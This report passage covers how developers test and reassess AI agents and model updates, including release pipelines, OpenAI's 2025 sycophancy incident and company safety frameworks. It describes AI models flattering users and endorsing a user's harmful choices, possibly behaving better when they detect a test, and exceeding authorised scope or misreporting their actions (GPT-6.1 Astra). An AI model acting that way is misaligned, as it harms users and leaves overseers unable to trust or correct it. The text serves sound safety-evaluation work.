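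The shop also needs scheduled full runs, even if it selects tests carefully after each change, because the list of 60 tests is only as accurate as the traces it is based on. A new model may call the refund tool in conversations where the old one did not, and a later fix to the tool's code would then affect tests that aren't on the list. A full run after each model change brings the list up to date.

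Scheduled runs also catch changes that nobody selected tests for, such as a vendor's adjustment to its request router, and small declines that each passed a sampled check. They supply the complete results that methods like CASPER learn from. Ndzomga keeps full runs for checking drift and for large jumps in ability, because a subset chosen for weaker agents can become uninformative once most new agents pass it. A full pass of the shop's 400 tests costs about $176 at $0.44 per run, so the shop could afford one every week. At $15 per test, a developer would pay $6,000 for a pass of the same size and might run the full suite only before major releases.

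## How do release pipelines catch what the test suite misses?

Even a full run of the shop's 400 tests covers only the situations someone thought to test. Developers therefore put a change through a *release pipeline*, a series of stages that starts with quick automatic checks and ends with real customers.

Suppose customers find the shop's agent cold, so a developer adds a line to the system prompt telling it to be warm and to settle complaints at first contact. The line also has an effect that nobody intended. The agent now gives refunds to some customers who aren't entitled to them but keep insisting. The new prompt goes through these stages:

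| Stage | Can detect | Can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Version record | A second component that changed by accident | Changes on a vendor's servers |
| Structural checks | Broken tool calls, lost history, wrong parameters | Poor decisions in situations the checks don't cover |
| Frozen regression suite | The return of known failures | Failures nobody has recorded |
| Broader suite | Side effects in other areas | Behaviour that no test measures |
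| Shadow run | Unusual responses to current messages | How customers react to the responses |
| Staged rollout | Effects on customers, speed and cost | Most rare or slow harms |
| Monitoring after full release | Rarer failures and gradual changes | Harms that no metric or complaint records |

### Before release

The version record lists the exact version of every component, along with settings such as reasoning effort. If it shows that the refund tool has changed as well as the prompt, the developer knows that a test would measure the combined effect of both changes. The shop can also use the record to see what to restore if the release goes wrong.

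Any change to the record should start the tests automatically, because a list of specific triggers can leave something out. The lists given earlier from *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* and *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* don't include default settings, although a lower default effort was one of the changes behind the Claude Code complaints.

*Structural tests* check what happens inside the product, as well as its final answer. *Automated structural testing*, a paper by engineers from BMW and Amazon Web Services, combines traces with two tools from ordinary software testing. An *assertion* compares the trace with the expected behaviour and stops the release if they differ. A *mock* stands in for the model and returns scripted responses instantly, at no cost.

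In one test of their prototype assistant for drivers, a customer gives a new phone number, and assertions check that the agent looked up the customer and passed the right number to the update tool. In another test, a mock scripts the start of a conversation, including a check of the car. The real model takes over when the customer asks for winter tyres, so every run is identical until the model has to make a decision. The engineers test single parts first, then the connections between them, then the whole product. A failure at one level stops the run before the more expensive levels begin.

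A mock returns whatever its script contains, so it can't reveal that a new model has started writing `$38.00`. The driver assistant's tests ran 135 of the 136 statements in its code, but code coverage doesn't measure how well the model handles conversations. The engineers report diagnosing faults faster, but they haven't compared development with and without these tests. The shop's new prompt passes because every tool call is well formed.

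The frozen regression suite, described earlier, comes next. For such suites, *Risk-based test framework* suggests several checks drawn partly from experience with an assistant in clinical research software:

- Plant fictitious names and record numbers in the documents, then try to get the assistant to reveal them.
- Ask about two patients who differ only in age, gender or ethnicity, and compare the answers.
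- Ask for something outside the product's purpose, such as a diagnosis, and check that the assistant refuses or redirects the user.
- Check that the logs hide sensitive data but keep enough detail to investigate an incident.

The framework suggests automating the third check partly by searching for refusal phrases. On its own, that search would pass the Fable 5.1 responses described earlier, which declined a request and then gave related practical details.

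The new prompt passes the frozen suite because the customers in that suite's fraud tests make a false claim once and never insist. Its tone scores improve on the broader suite. That suite could also have exposed a side effect, as Anthropic's broader evaluations did with the length limit in Claude Code, but only if it had included a test with a persistent customer.

### Shadow runs

In a *shadow run*, the new version receives copies of live messages while the old version keeps serving customers. The shop records the new version's responses but doesn't send them. It also has to give the new version a harmless copy of the refund tool, or some customers would be refunded twice. Because each customer replies to the old version, the shop can fairly judge only the new version's next response, not a whole conversation.

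A shadow run has a good chance of exposing the fault in the new prompt. When the old version refuses a refund, some customers insist, and the new version has to respond to those messages. If the new version requests refunds in 11% of conversations and the old version in 8%, someone should read the extra cases. However, a developer who wanted complaints settled quickly might see the increase as a success.

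The closest published equivalent at a large scale is OpenAI's replay of recorded conversations, which Williams and colleagues tested. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in 2025, so even if each had sent only one message a week, a behaviour at that limit would have occurred 2,500 times a week.

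Real conversations are also useful because models often recognise artificial tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from real use or from an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with 99% to 100% of traditional tests. It seemed to recognise most of the tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a traditional suite will make it look safer than it is.

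After detecting a problem, a team still has to decide whether to release. When OpenAI simulated its employees' use of GPT-5.5 as a coding agent, the model misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, and OpenAI still released it. That may have been reasonable if the rates were low enough. *Risk-based test framework* recommends deciding in advance which results will block a release and which will call for further review, because otherwise even good tests may not affect the decision.

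### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, the shop might give the new prompt to 1% of customers, then 10%, then everyone. If it randomly assigns customers to the old and new versions and compares the results, it is running an *A/B test*. Both groups should use the product during the same period. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more within one ChatGPT deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. So if the shop compared this week with last week, it could blame an update for a change the update didn't cause.

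Small release stages limit the harm from a bad update but also make it harder to detect. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 conversations a day, and the update causes a serious error in one of every 1,000. In a stage that covers 1% of conversations, the new version handles 700 in a week, and the error has only about a 50% chance of occurring in that time. After full release, it occurs about ten times a day.

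The shop should also set a stopping rule before the rollout, such as returning to the old prompt (a *rollback*) if refunds rise by more than one per 100 conversations. Rolling back a prompt might take minutes, but it won't recover refunds already paid. Customers who insisted and got their money will probably rate the agent highly, so a shop that watches only ratings would give the new prompt to everyone.

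### OpenAI's sycophancy update

OpenAI made a similar mistake in April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o in ChatGPT noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that its responses were too focused on pleasing the user. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a *reward signal*, a score that training uses to make some responses more likely. This one came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

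In an invented example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.95. Training on the main signal alone favours the honest answer. If the two signals count equally, the honest answer averages 0.70 and the flattering one 0.775, so training favours the flattering answer.

Before release, OpenAI's evaluations on fixed test sets generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. Its safety evaluations mostly concerned malicious users. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. Some experts who tried the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy either, although OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour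 discourage it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process.

OpenAI had good numbers for the update, but its testers were uneasy. It released the update anyway and later called this "the wrong call". The A/B result was weaker evidence than it seemed because the test counted thumbs-up ratings, and the training had just rewarded responses that earn them. Users would probably have rated the update well whether or not its answers were good for them.

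OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. It watched early use for two days, and by Sunday something was clearly wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects conversations that users reported. In one, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT's reply included "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people, but it might not have revealed the problem any sooner, because a small group had already used the update and rated it well. To catch the problem, someone needed to read the conversations or measure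 the flattery.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test results were good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

OpenAI adopted the sycophancy tests within months. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the fast version of GPT-5 on a fixed set of messages, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. These A/B tests measured sycophancy itself rather than whether users liked the responses. However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so part of the improvement may come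 from the model learning to match the grader's criteria. If the grader fails to detect subtle flattery, it will also fail to detect it in live conversations.

Testing then expanded to related harms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* extends the standard tests for future models to cover emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide. OpenAI's *Addendum to the GPT-5 system card* compares the August and October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model, partly on newly created test sets.

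OpenAI also began to use real conversations before release. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* describes a first pilot of the replay method, which OpenAI repeated for GPT-5.5. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety Overview* reports a simulation using more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's external tool-use traffic for misaligned behaviour, which it says takes significant computing power.

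Smaller updates now get their own safety reports, such as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026).

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised scope and one about reporting the actions it had taken. Gangwar (2026) adds in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that the model was expected to be much better at working without human help. OpenAI therefore gave up a more capable product, as its 2025 promise required. The decision was easier than the one in April 2025 because this time the evaluations showed the problem.

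Outsiders can check only part of this. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Its safety and alignment chapters have no separate heading for sycophancy, though OpenAI may measure it under another name.

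### How test suites age

Even an unedited test suite becomes less useful over time, as some tests become too easy. OpenAI found that recent models scored almost perfectly on its standard test of disallowed content, so the test no longer revealed small changes in safety. OpenAI introduced a harder set with longer conversations that resemble real use. An easy test, like the shop's crude fraud attempts, is still worth keeping to catch a sudden failure.

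Other tests leak into training. A vendor may train a new model on web pages that contain public test questions. A developer may also fit a prompt to the test questions, which is a risk in Tursio's procedure. The shop can check for this by writing new tests of similar difficulty. If the agent passes 98% of the old fraud tests and 85% of the new ones, 85% is probably closer to how it will perform with customers.

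How people use a product also changes. OpenAI says that people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much less a year before the sycophancy incident, and that it had not made this use a primary focus. The settings people use matter too. In August 2026, OpenAI ran its safety evaluations at the product's lowest reasoning settings because most use happens there. The shop would have reason to add tests if it started selling a new kind of product or if customers suddenly sent more photos.

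Some test items are wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* attributes a low score of 0.868 for hateful content to requests to translate hateful text, and OpenAI's policies allow such translation.

Incidents are a good source of new tests. *Automated structural testing* describes how to turn a customer's complaint into a test. The developer takes the customer's messages from the trace, writes a test that reproduces the failure, and changes the product until the test passes. A mock can recreate the earlier part of a long conversation. *Risk-based test framework* recommends turning successful attacks into tests too. OpenAI's recent safety reports include a section on cases that users flagged.

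Adding these tests makes scores harder to compare. Suppose the agent passes 380 of the shop's 400 tests, or 95%, and the shop adds 20 incidents that the agent currently fails. The score drops to 380 out of 420, or 90.5%, although the product hasn't changed. The shop should keep a fixed set of tests with its own score, report the new tests separately, and run the old version on the new tests too. If a test in the fixed set turns out to be wrong, the shop should remove it from both versions' results.

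Complaints are also a biased sample. A customer who gets an undeserved refund won't complain, just as a user who enjoys flattery may not report it. The shop should therefore draw some tests from conversations that seemed to go well, too.

### Can live monitoring replace testing?

OpenAI's sycophancy incident is a reason to rely more on live monitoring. The company's formal checks missed the problem, but live use revealed it within days. OpenAI concluded that its evaluations won't catch everything and that real use helps it notice subtle changes in tone or style. Monitoring also covers situations that nobody thought to test. A small developer may gain more from a 1% rollout with automatic rollback than from another thousand tests.

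But monitoring finds problems only after customers have encountered them, and a rollback can't undo a decision someone has already made on bad advice. Monitoring also depends on a clear signal. Anthropic at first couldn't distinguish the Claude Code complaints from normal variation in feedback, and in OpenAI's A/B test, users' ratings favored the worse version.

Harms that develop slowly are particularly hard to detect. OpenAI says emotional dependency is difficult to measure, partly because it currently seems uncommon. It may also take months to develop, so a two-week A/B test could end well before it appears. The shop could have the same problem if customers gradually told each other that insisting gets a refund.

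Monitoring works best for failures that are frequent, easy to see and reversible, such as tool errors or slow replies. The shop can make some other failures reversible too. If it holds refunds from a new version for a day before paying them, it has time to find and cancel undeserved ones, although honest customers wait longer for their money.

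## How do developers decide which updates need a new full assessment?

Holding refunds for a day makes a bad update less harmful, so the shop can justify less testing before release. A developer can estimate how much testing an update deserves by comparing the cost with the loss that testing should prevent:

largest justified cost = chance of a serious regression × harm it would cause × share of such regressions that testing detects

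Suppose the shop estimates a 5% chance that a new model causes a serious regression, which would cost $200,000 in wrong refunds and lost customers. A full retest that detects 80% of such regressions is then worth up to 0.05 × $200,000 × 0.8 = $8,000. At $176 a pass, that would pay for about 45 passes of the shop's 400 tests.

The shop should also compare the full retest with a cheaper one. If a quick run of the core tests would detect half of the serious regressions, it would prevent an expected loss of $5,000. The full retest would prevent another $3,000, so it is worth at most that much more than the quick run. If holding refunds cut the harm to $50,000, the full retest would be worth only $2,000 in total. If the shop would release the new model whatever the tests found, it shouldn't pay for them.

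The 5% is the hardest number to estimate. Even if none of the shop's last 20 updates caused a serious regression, the 95% upper bound on the chance of one is 14%, which would justify spending $22,400.

### Harms that are too large or too vague to price

The calculation is unreliable for catastrophes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For a $200 billion harm that testing would detect 80% of the time, a 1 in 100,000 chance that an update causes it justifies $1.6 million of testing, while a 1 in 10 million chance justifies $16,000. Developers can't learn from experience which chance is right, since it would take about 300,000 updates without a catastrophe to show that the chance is below 1 in 100,000.

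Most of the damage would also fall on people outside the company. A developer that counted only its own losses would test too little, because it can't lose more than it owns. Other harms, such as emotional dependency, are hard to measure. For severe risks, the leading developers therefore mostly base the decision on what a model can do and how much has changed since the last assessment.

### The triggers at three companies

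Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that sets out how the company assesses and limits the most serious risks. A central idea in all three is the *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon.

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, rather than with each new model. Between reports, it publishes an analysis of a single model in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when an internal model's risks "significantly exceed" those of the models already analysed. Anthropic then has 30 days to publish.

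OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment that has "a plausible chance of ..." and poses risks that no existing safeguards report addresses. Its examples are every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, agents that substantially extend what AI can do, significant changes in how it deploys an existing model, and small updates with unexpectedly large gains.

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, partly to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under it, OpenAI updates a model's risk report when the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". Further training, a serious incident or a riskier integration into OpenAI's own systems could do this. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It makes exceptions if a model's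 capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework is still the foundation of its approach, though eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the clearest procedure for later versions of a model. The company runs a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment, though it may exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. After each later round of training, it runs a less intensive check that considers the model's origin, size, types of input and output, and scores on general benchmarks. It repeats the full assessment only if the model has "meaningful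 new capabilities or material increases in performance" and the company believes these could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Before deciding, it may run lightweight versions of the tests for dangerous capabilities.

| Possible trigger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Yes, if significant | Yes, if the model could plausibly reach a new threshold | Yes, if material and relevant to the accepted risk |
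| Training compute | No longer | Helps decide which models the 2026 framework covers | No fixed amount, but model size is part of the check |
| Elapsed time | Report every 3–6 months | Decision every 6 months, with exceptions | No fixed interval in the assessment rules |
| New deployment setting | Internal use counts if the risks are significantly higher | Yes, including fine-tuning, release of weights and major features | First external deployment |
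| Changed safeguards | Anthropic tracks and reports noteworthy changes | Review if safeguards seem not to work as expected | Part of the assessment for models that reach a risk level |

Anthropic used to have a numerical trigger for comprehensive assessments. From October 2024, its policy called for one after a fourfold increase in *effective compute* or six months of accumulated improvements from further training. Effective compute combines raw computing power with efficiency, so tripling both makes a ninefold increase. Anthropic had lengthened the interval from three months because teams were spending their time on frequent evaluations instead of more thorough tests and better methods.

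A numerical trigger leaves less room for argument than "significantly more capable", but it would miss a new harness or tool that makes a model more dangerous without further training. The current wording can cover more kinds of change, but it relies on the company's judgement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that framework, criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability. OpenAI likewise refers ambiguous cases to an internal advisory group.

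The decision about whether an update needs a new full assessment may rest on little evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It found that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous ability had become too easy to be informative, so the company's conclusion about whether its models could automate AI research rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

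The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed too, which matters because an assessment is more useful if a bad result would stop a release. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. Anthropic still commits to delay in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

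### Do prompts, tools and classifiers count?

OpenAI's framework is the broadest of the three because it covers deployments and agents as well as models. A new tool or harness could call for a new assessment if it greatly extended what an agent can do, as could a major new feature that made the old reports inapplicable. Rewording a system prompt would rarely call for one. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mainly assess models, although Google DeepMind tests its models with harnesses and extra computing power to anticipate the systems people will build. Anthropic also evaluates every prompt change in Claude Code, as described earlier, but this is a separate quality check.

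The frameworks describe safeguard classifiers mainly as protections that make a model's risk acceptable. Anthropic commits to keeping its safeguards as described in its Risk Reports, or to tracking and reporting noteworthy changes, generally in the next report. It could therefore use a loosened classifier for months before publicly explaining the change.

A classifier protects only the conversations it screens, even if the classifier itself hasn't changed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026, a gap the company disclosed in August 2026. Retesting the model or the classifier would not have revealed the gap. Finding it required checking that every route to the model passed through the classifier. The shop would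 need to do the same check if it added a phone line to its web chat.

None of these frameworks would help the shop decide when to retest, because the fraud it faces is far less serious than severe harm. The shop could set its own triggers for a retest, such as a new model, a higher refund limit, any new tool that moves money, or a new group of customers.

### Results carried over from an earlier model

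Developers save work by applying an old assessment to a similar new model. Anthropic (2025) planned for this in a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Most of the evidence came from Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had studied especially closely, and the report listed the conditions for applying its conclusions to a later model. Anthropic found that Opus 4.1 met these conditions because its capabilities and risks were similar to those of Opus 4, so the Opus 4 analysis covered it too. Anthropic did not do the same for Sonnet 4.5.

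Anthropic's 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 cites experience with earlier models as one reason to expect that the model has no dangerous goals, and adds a new alignment assessment from before its release. In April 2026, between two regular Risk Reports, Anthropic published a separate report on Claude Mythos Preview and discussed in it how far the findings apply to future models. Anthropic's current policy allows it to avoid repetition by analysing similar models together, if it justifies the grouping.

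Anthropic reran the tests on single harmful requests and the automated attacks for Fable 5.1, a point release. The new model resisted the attacks about as well as Fable 5 but gave more harmful responses when it had no system prompt. Anthropic would have missed this increase if it had assumed the models were similar enough to reuse the old result.

OpenAI has a standing rule for models that it derives from another model by *distillation* (training a model on another's outputs), fine-tuning or compression. If the original was below the "High" capability threshold, the new model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. This exemption would not apply to a small model derived from GPT-6 Astra, because *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, places Astra at the higher "Critical" level for cybersecurity.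 OpenAI assigned that level after an earlier finding that Astra might reach it led to further tests.

OpenAI also expects most deployments to reuse existing safeguards with little new stress-testing. Reuse is reasonable for controls that don't depend on the model, such as checks on who may use it, but riskier for a classifier that screens answers, because a new model may word them differently. The shop could reuse its earlier test results for the refund tool's code, but should rerun the fraud attempts.

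### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second regular Risk Report of the year on 14 August 2026, with a coverage date of 15 July. Regular reports cover every model publicly available on the coverage date. They must also cover internal models whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. This includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

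The August report included an unreleased model, "Model 2". Anthropic describes it in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) as one of many exploratory versions that it trains and evaluates without intending to release. A rule that applied only to public releases would have excluded it. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

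A developer can start using a model internally before outsiders learn anything about it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, approves relevant deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments. If Anthropic deploys such a model internally between two Risk Reports, it must explain in the next report how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a separate stage for internal deployment, in which OpenAI tests a model's alignment and monitors the model closely before the protections for external release apply.

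Reviewing a past decision helps only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review in November, almost four months after the coverage date. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi writes that even the month between coverage and publication now seems like a long time.

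### What application builders do

Most companies that build on these models have no published rule for reassessment, and they often have to switch models because a vendor retires the one they use. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) studies how they respond, using public code on GitHub. Kim searched for commits (saved code changes) whose descriptions mentioned retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and found 22,555 in 17,703 projects, dating from 2024 to 2026.

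Kim matched commits to retirements by comparing the model named in each commit message with the vendors' official retirement dates. The message also had to contain a word such as "migrate" or "replace". Kim removed automatic updates and commits that moved a project *to* the retired model. This left 5,139 commits, of which 3,933 concerned models that vendors had already shut down.

Two people then independently read a sample of 300. They found that 62% were genuine migrations, and the others included updates to lists of models and unrelated changes. False matches were more common before the shutdown date than after it, so Kim weighted the results to correct for this. The weighting raised the share of migrations that happened after shutdown from 72% in the raw data to an estimated 82% (95% confidence interval 79% to 84%).

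Among genuine migrations after shutdown, the readers classed 40% as repairs to a live product, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14% as tidying up. Roughly a third of all migrations were therefore clear repairs after shutdown, and the 82% figure does not show that 82% of the applications broke. Some failures were hard to notice. One tool for identifying dog breeds handled the error by always answering "Golden Retriever".

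Developers tended to migrate earlier when they had longer notice of a shutdown. In the raw data, 79% to 97% of Anthropic-related migrations were late for shutdowns announced 60 to 76 days ahead, compared with about 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice. In Kim's statistical model, doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late migration by 61% to 65%.

Notice length may not be the only cause, however. Moving off the Assistants API required developers to rewrite code instead of changing a model name, which may have encouraged them to plan. Among Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest notice (114 days) but also the highest share of late migrations (98% of 53 commits). Across the 13 retirements with known notice periods, the correlation between notice length and late migration was moderate and could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.06).

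Only 4.5% of the matched commit messages mention an evaluation or regression suite, but developers may have tested without saying so. They may have run tests on a private system or tried the change by hand before committing it, and many wouldn't think to mention a routine check. When Kim looked at the code itself, 11% of the commits added a line that checked or evaluated something. Kim couldn't see private commercial code or projects that changed models without naming the old one. Recorded evaluation therefore seems uncommon in public projects, but the evidence doesn't show how often developers retest.

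Experience didn't seem to make late migrations less common. In 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73% of migrations were late both the first time and afterwards, although the later fixes came sooner. Kim suggests an automatic check that compares the model names in a project's code with the vendors' retirement dates and fails before the deadline. For the shop, this check should fail early enough to leave time for a full retest.

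### Small updates that add up

If a rule exempts small updates, capability gains can add up unnoticed, like the small declines described earlier. Suppose a company reassesses a model when its score on a capability measure rises by 10%, and each update raises the score by 3%. The company will never reassess if it compares each update only with the one before, even though ten updates raise the score by 34%. Comparing each update with the last fully assessed version would trigger an assessment at the fourth update, when the total gain reaches 12.6%.

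Google DeepMind uses the second method, measuring change from the last version that had a full assessment, so small gains add up. Anthropic's comparison is less strict because the reference group includes any model whose relevant risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, even in a system card. If every point release came with a brief analysis, each new model might look only slightly more capable than the last one analysed. The regular Risk Report limits this problem because it covers all public models, whether or not any single update was large.

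The expected-loss rule has the same weakness when a developer applies it to one update at a time. Suppose each edit to the shop's prompt has a 0.5% chance of causing a serious regression that would cost $200,000, and a full assessment costs $2,000 and detects 80% of such regressions. A single edit justifies spending only $800 on testing, so the shop would never run the assessment. By the third edit, the chance that at least one has caused a serious regression is about 1.5%, which justifies spending about $2,400. The shop should therefore add up the risk since its last full assessment. Even then, a fault from the first edit could already have harmed customers.

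Cumulative triggers also miss changes in anything they don't measure. A company that tracks only capability won't notice that several small changes have each let a few more harmful requests past its classifiers. OpenAI's sycophancy update combined changes that each looked beneficial alone, and a capability score would not have measured their combined effect on flattery.

Fixed dates cover this gap because they don't depend on anyone noticing a change, but they can leave faults undiscovered until the next assessment. If faults appear at a steady rate and only the scheduled assessment finds them, a fault lasts three months on average with an assessment every six months, and six weeks with one every three months. The shorter interval costs about twice as much and, as Anthropic found, can leave less time to improve the tests. OpenAI's six-monthly decision is weaker than a fixed reassessment because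 the company may conclude that the report doesn't need an update. The shop could sensibly combine a full assessment every six months with an earlier one whenever the accumulated risk justifies the cost.

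## When do laws and regulators require reassessment after a change?

The shop's six-monthly assessment would be voluntary. The EU and US rules that require reassessment cover either products with certain sensitive uses or the largest models, and a refund agent is neither.

| Rules | What they regulate | Change that triggers a duty | What has to be redone | Who has to do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
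| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Products for listed uses, such as hiring | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | The conformity assessment | The provider, or whoever made the change |
| EU Code of Practice | The most capable general-purpose models | Anything that undermines the reasons for accepting the model's risk | The risk assessment and model report | The model's provider, if it signed the Code |
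| Laws of California, New York and Illinois | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Release of a new or "substantially modified" model | A public transparency report | The model's developer |
| US medical-device law | Medical devices, including their software | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | An application to the regulator, unless an authorised plan covers the change | The manufacturer |

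### High-risk products in the European Union

The AI Act applies its strictest product rules to *high-risk* systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside safety check. Others have purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, which the law firm Arthur Cox groups into biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. Hiring falls under employment, but refunds for kettles aren't covered. Suppose the shop builds a second agent that ranks job applicants and has the same kinds of parts as the first.

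As the *provider* of this hiring agent, the shop must carry out a *conformity assessment* to show that the agent meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, robustness, data quality and human oversight. It must repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, defines this as a change that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The modified system then counts as a new one. The shop must reassess it even if the current user simply keeps using the system, according to the Act's wording in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*.

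Recital 128, in the Act's introductory text, is broader than the Act's definition. It calls for a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example. The difference matters because a developer usually can't tell whether a change has affected accuracy until it has run the tests. Under the definition, the shop could test a new prompt, show that accuracy and bias had stayed within its limits, and carry on without a new assessment. The recital might require one simply because the prompt could have had an effect. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't override its articles, so the definition should carry more weight. The shop would still need a test large enough to rule out an unacceptable decline.

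CERRE cites the Blue Guide, the Commission's non-binding handbook on EU product rules, under which a manufacturer doing a new assessment need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification doesn't affect. This legal form of test selection would save a lot of work after a fix to one tool's code but very little after a change of model.

The duty to reassess can also move to another company. CERRE describes a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department later uses the system to judge employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. If the original assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are likely to be a substantial modification. The retailer then becomes the provider and takes on a provider's duties.

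Four milder versions of the case are harder to decide:

- The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies, with no technical change.
- It retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, and accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version, which significantly affects accuracy.

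CERRE doesn't give a firm answer for any of them. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE suggests that the guidelines should list changes that do and don't qualify, as EU guidance on medical-device software already does.

None of this binds the shop yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. According to Arthur Cox, the rules for Annex III systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Under Article 111, most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly. An update could therefore bring an old hiring agent under the Act for the first time.

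### Changes planned in advance

The definition covers only changes that the first assessment did not foresee, so a provider can reduce later work by assessing more at the start. The shop could assess its hiring agent with three models instead of one and then switch between them. This would cost more at first. CERRE calls the breadth of the initial assessment a strategic choice.

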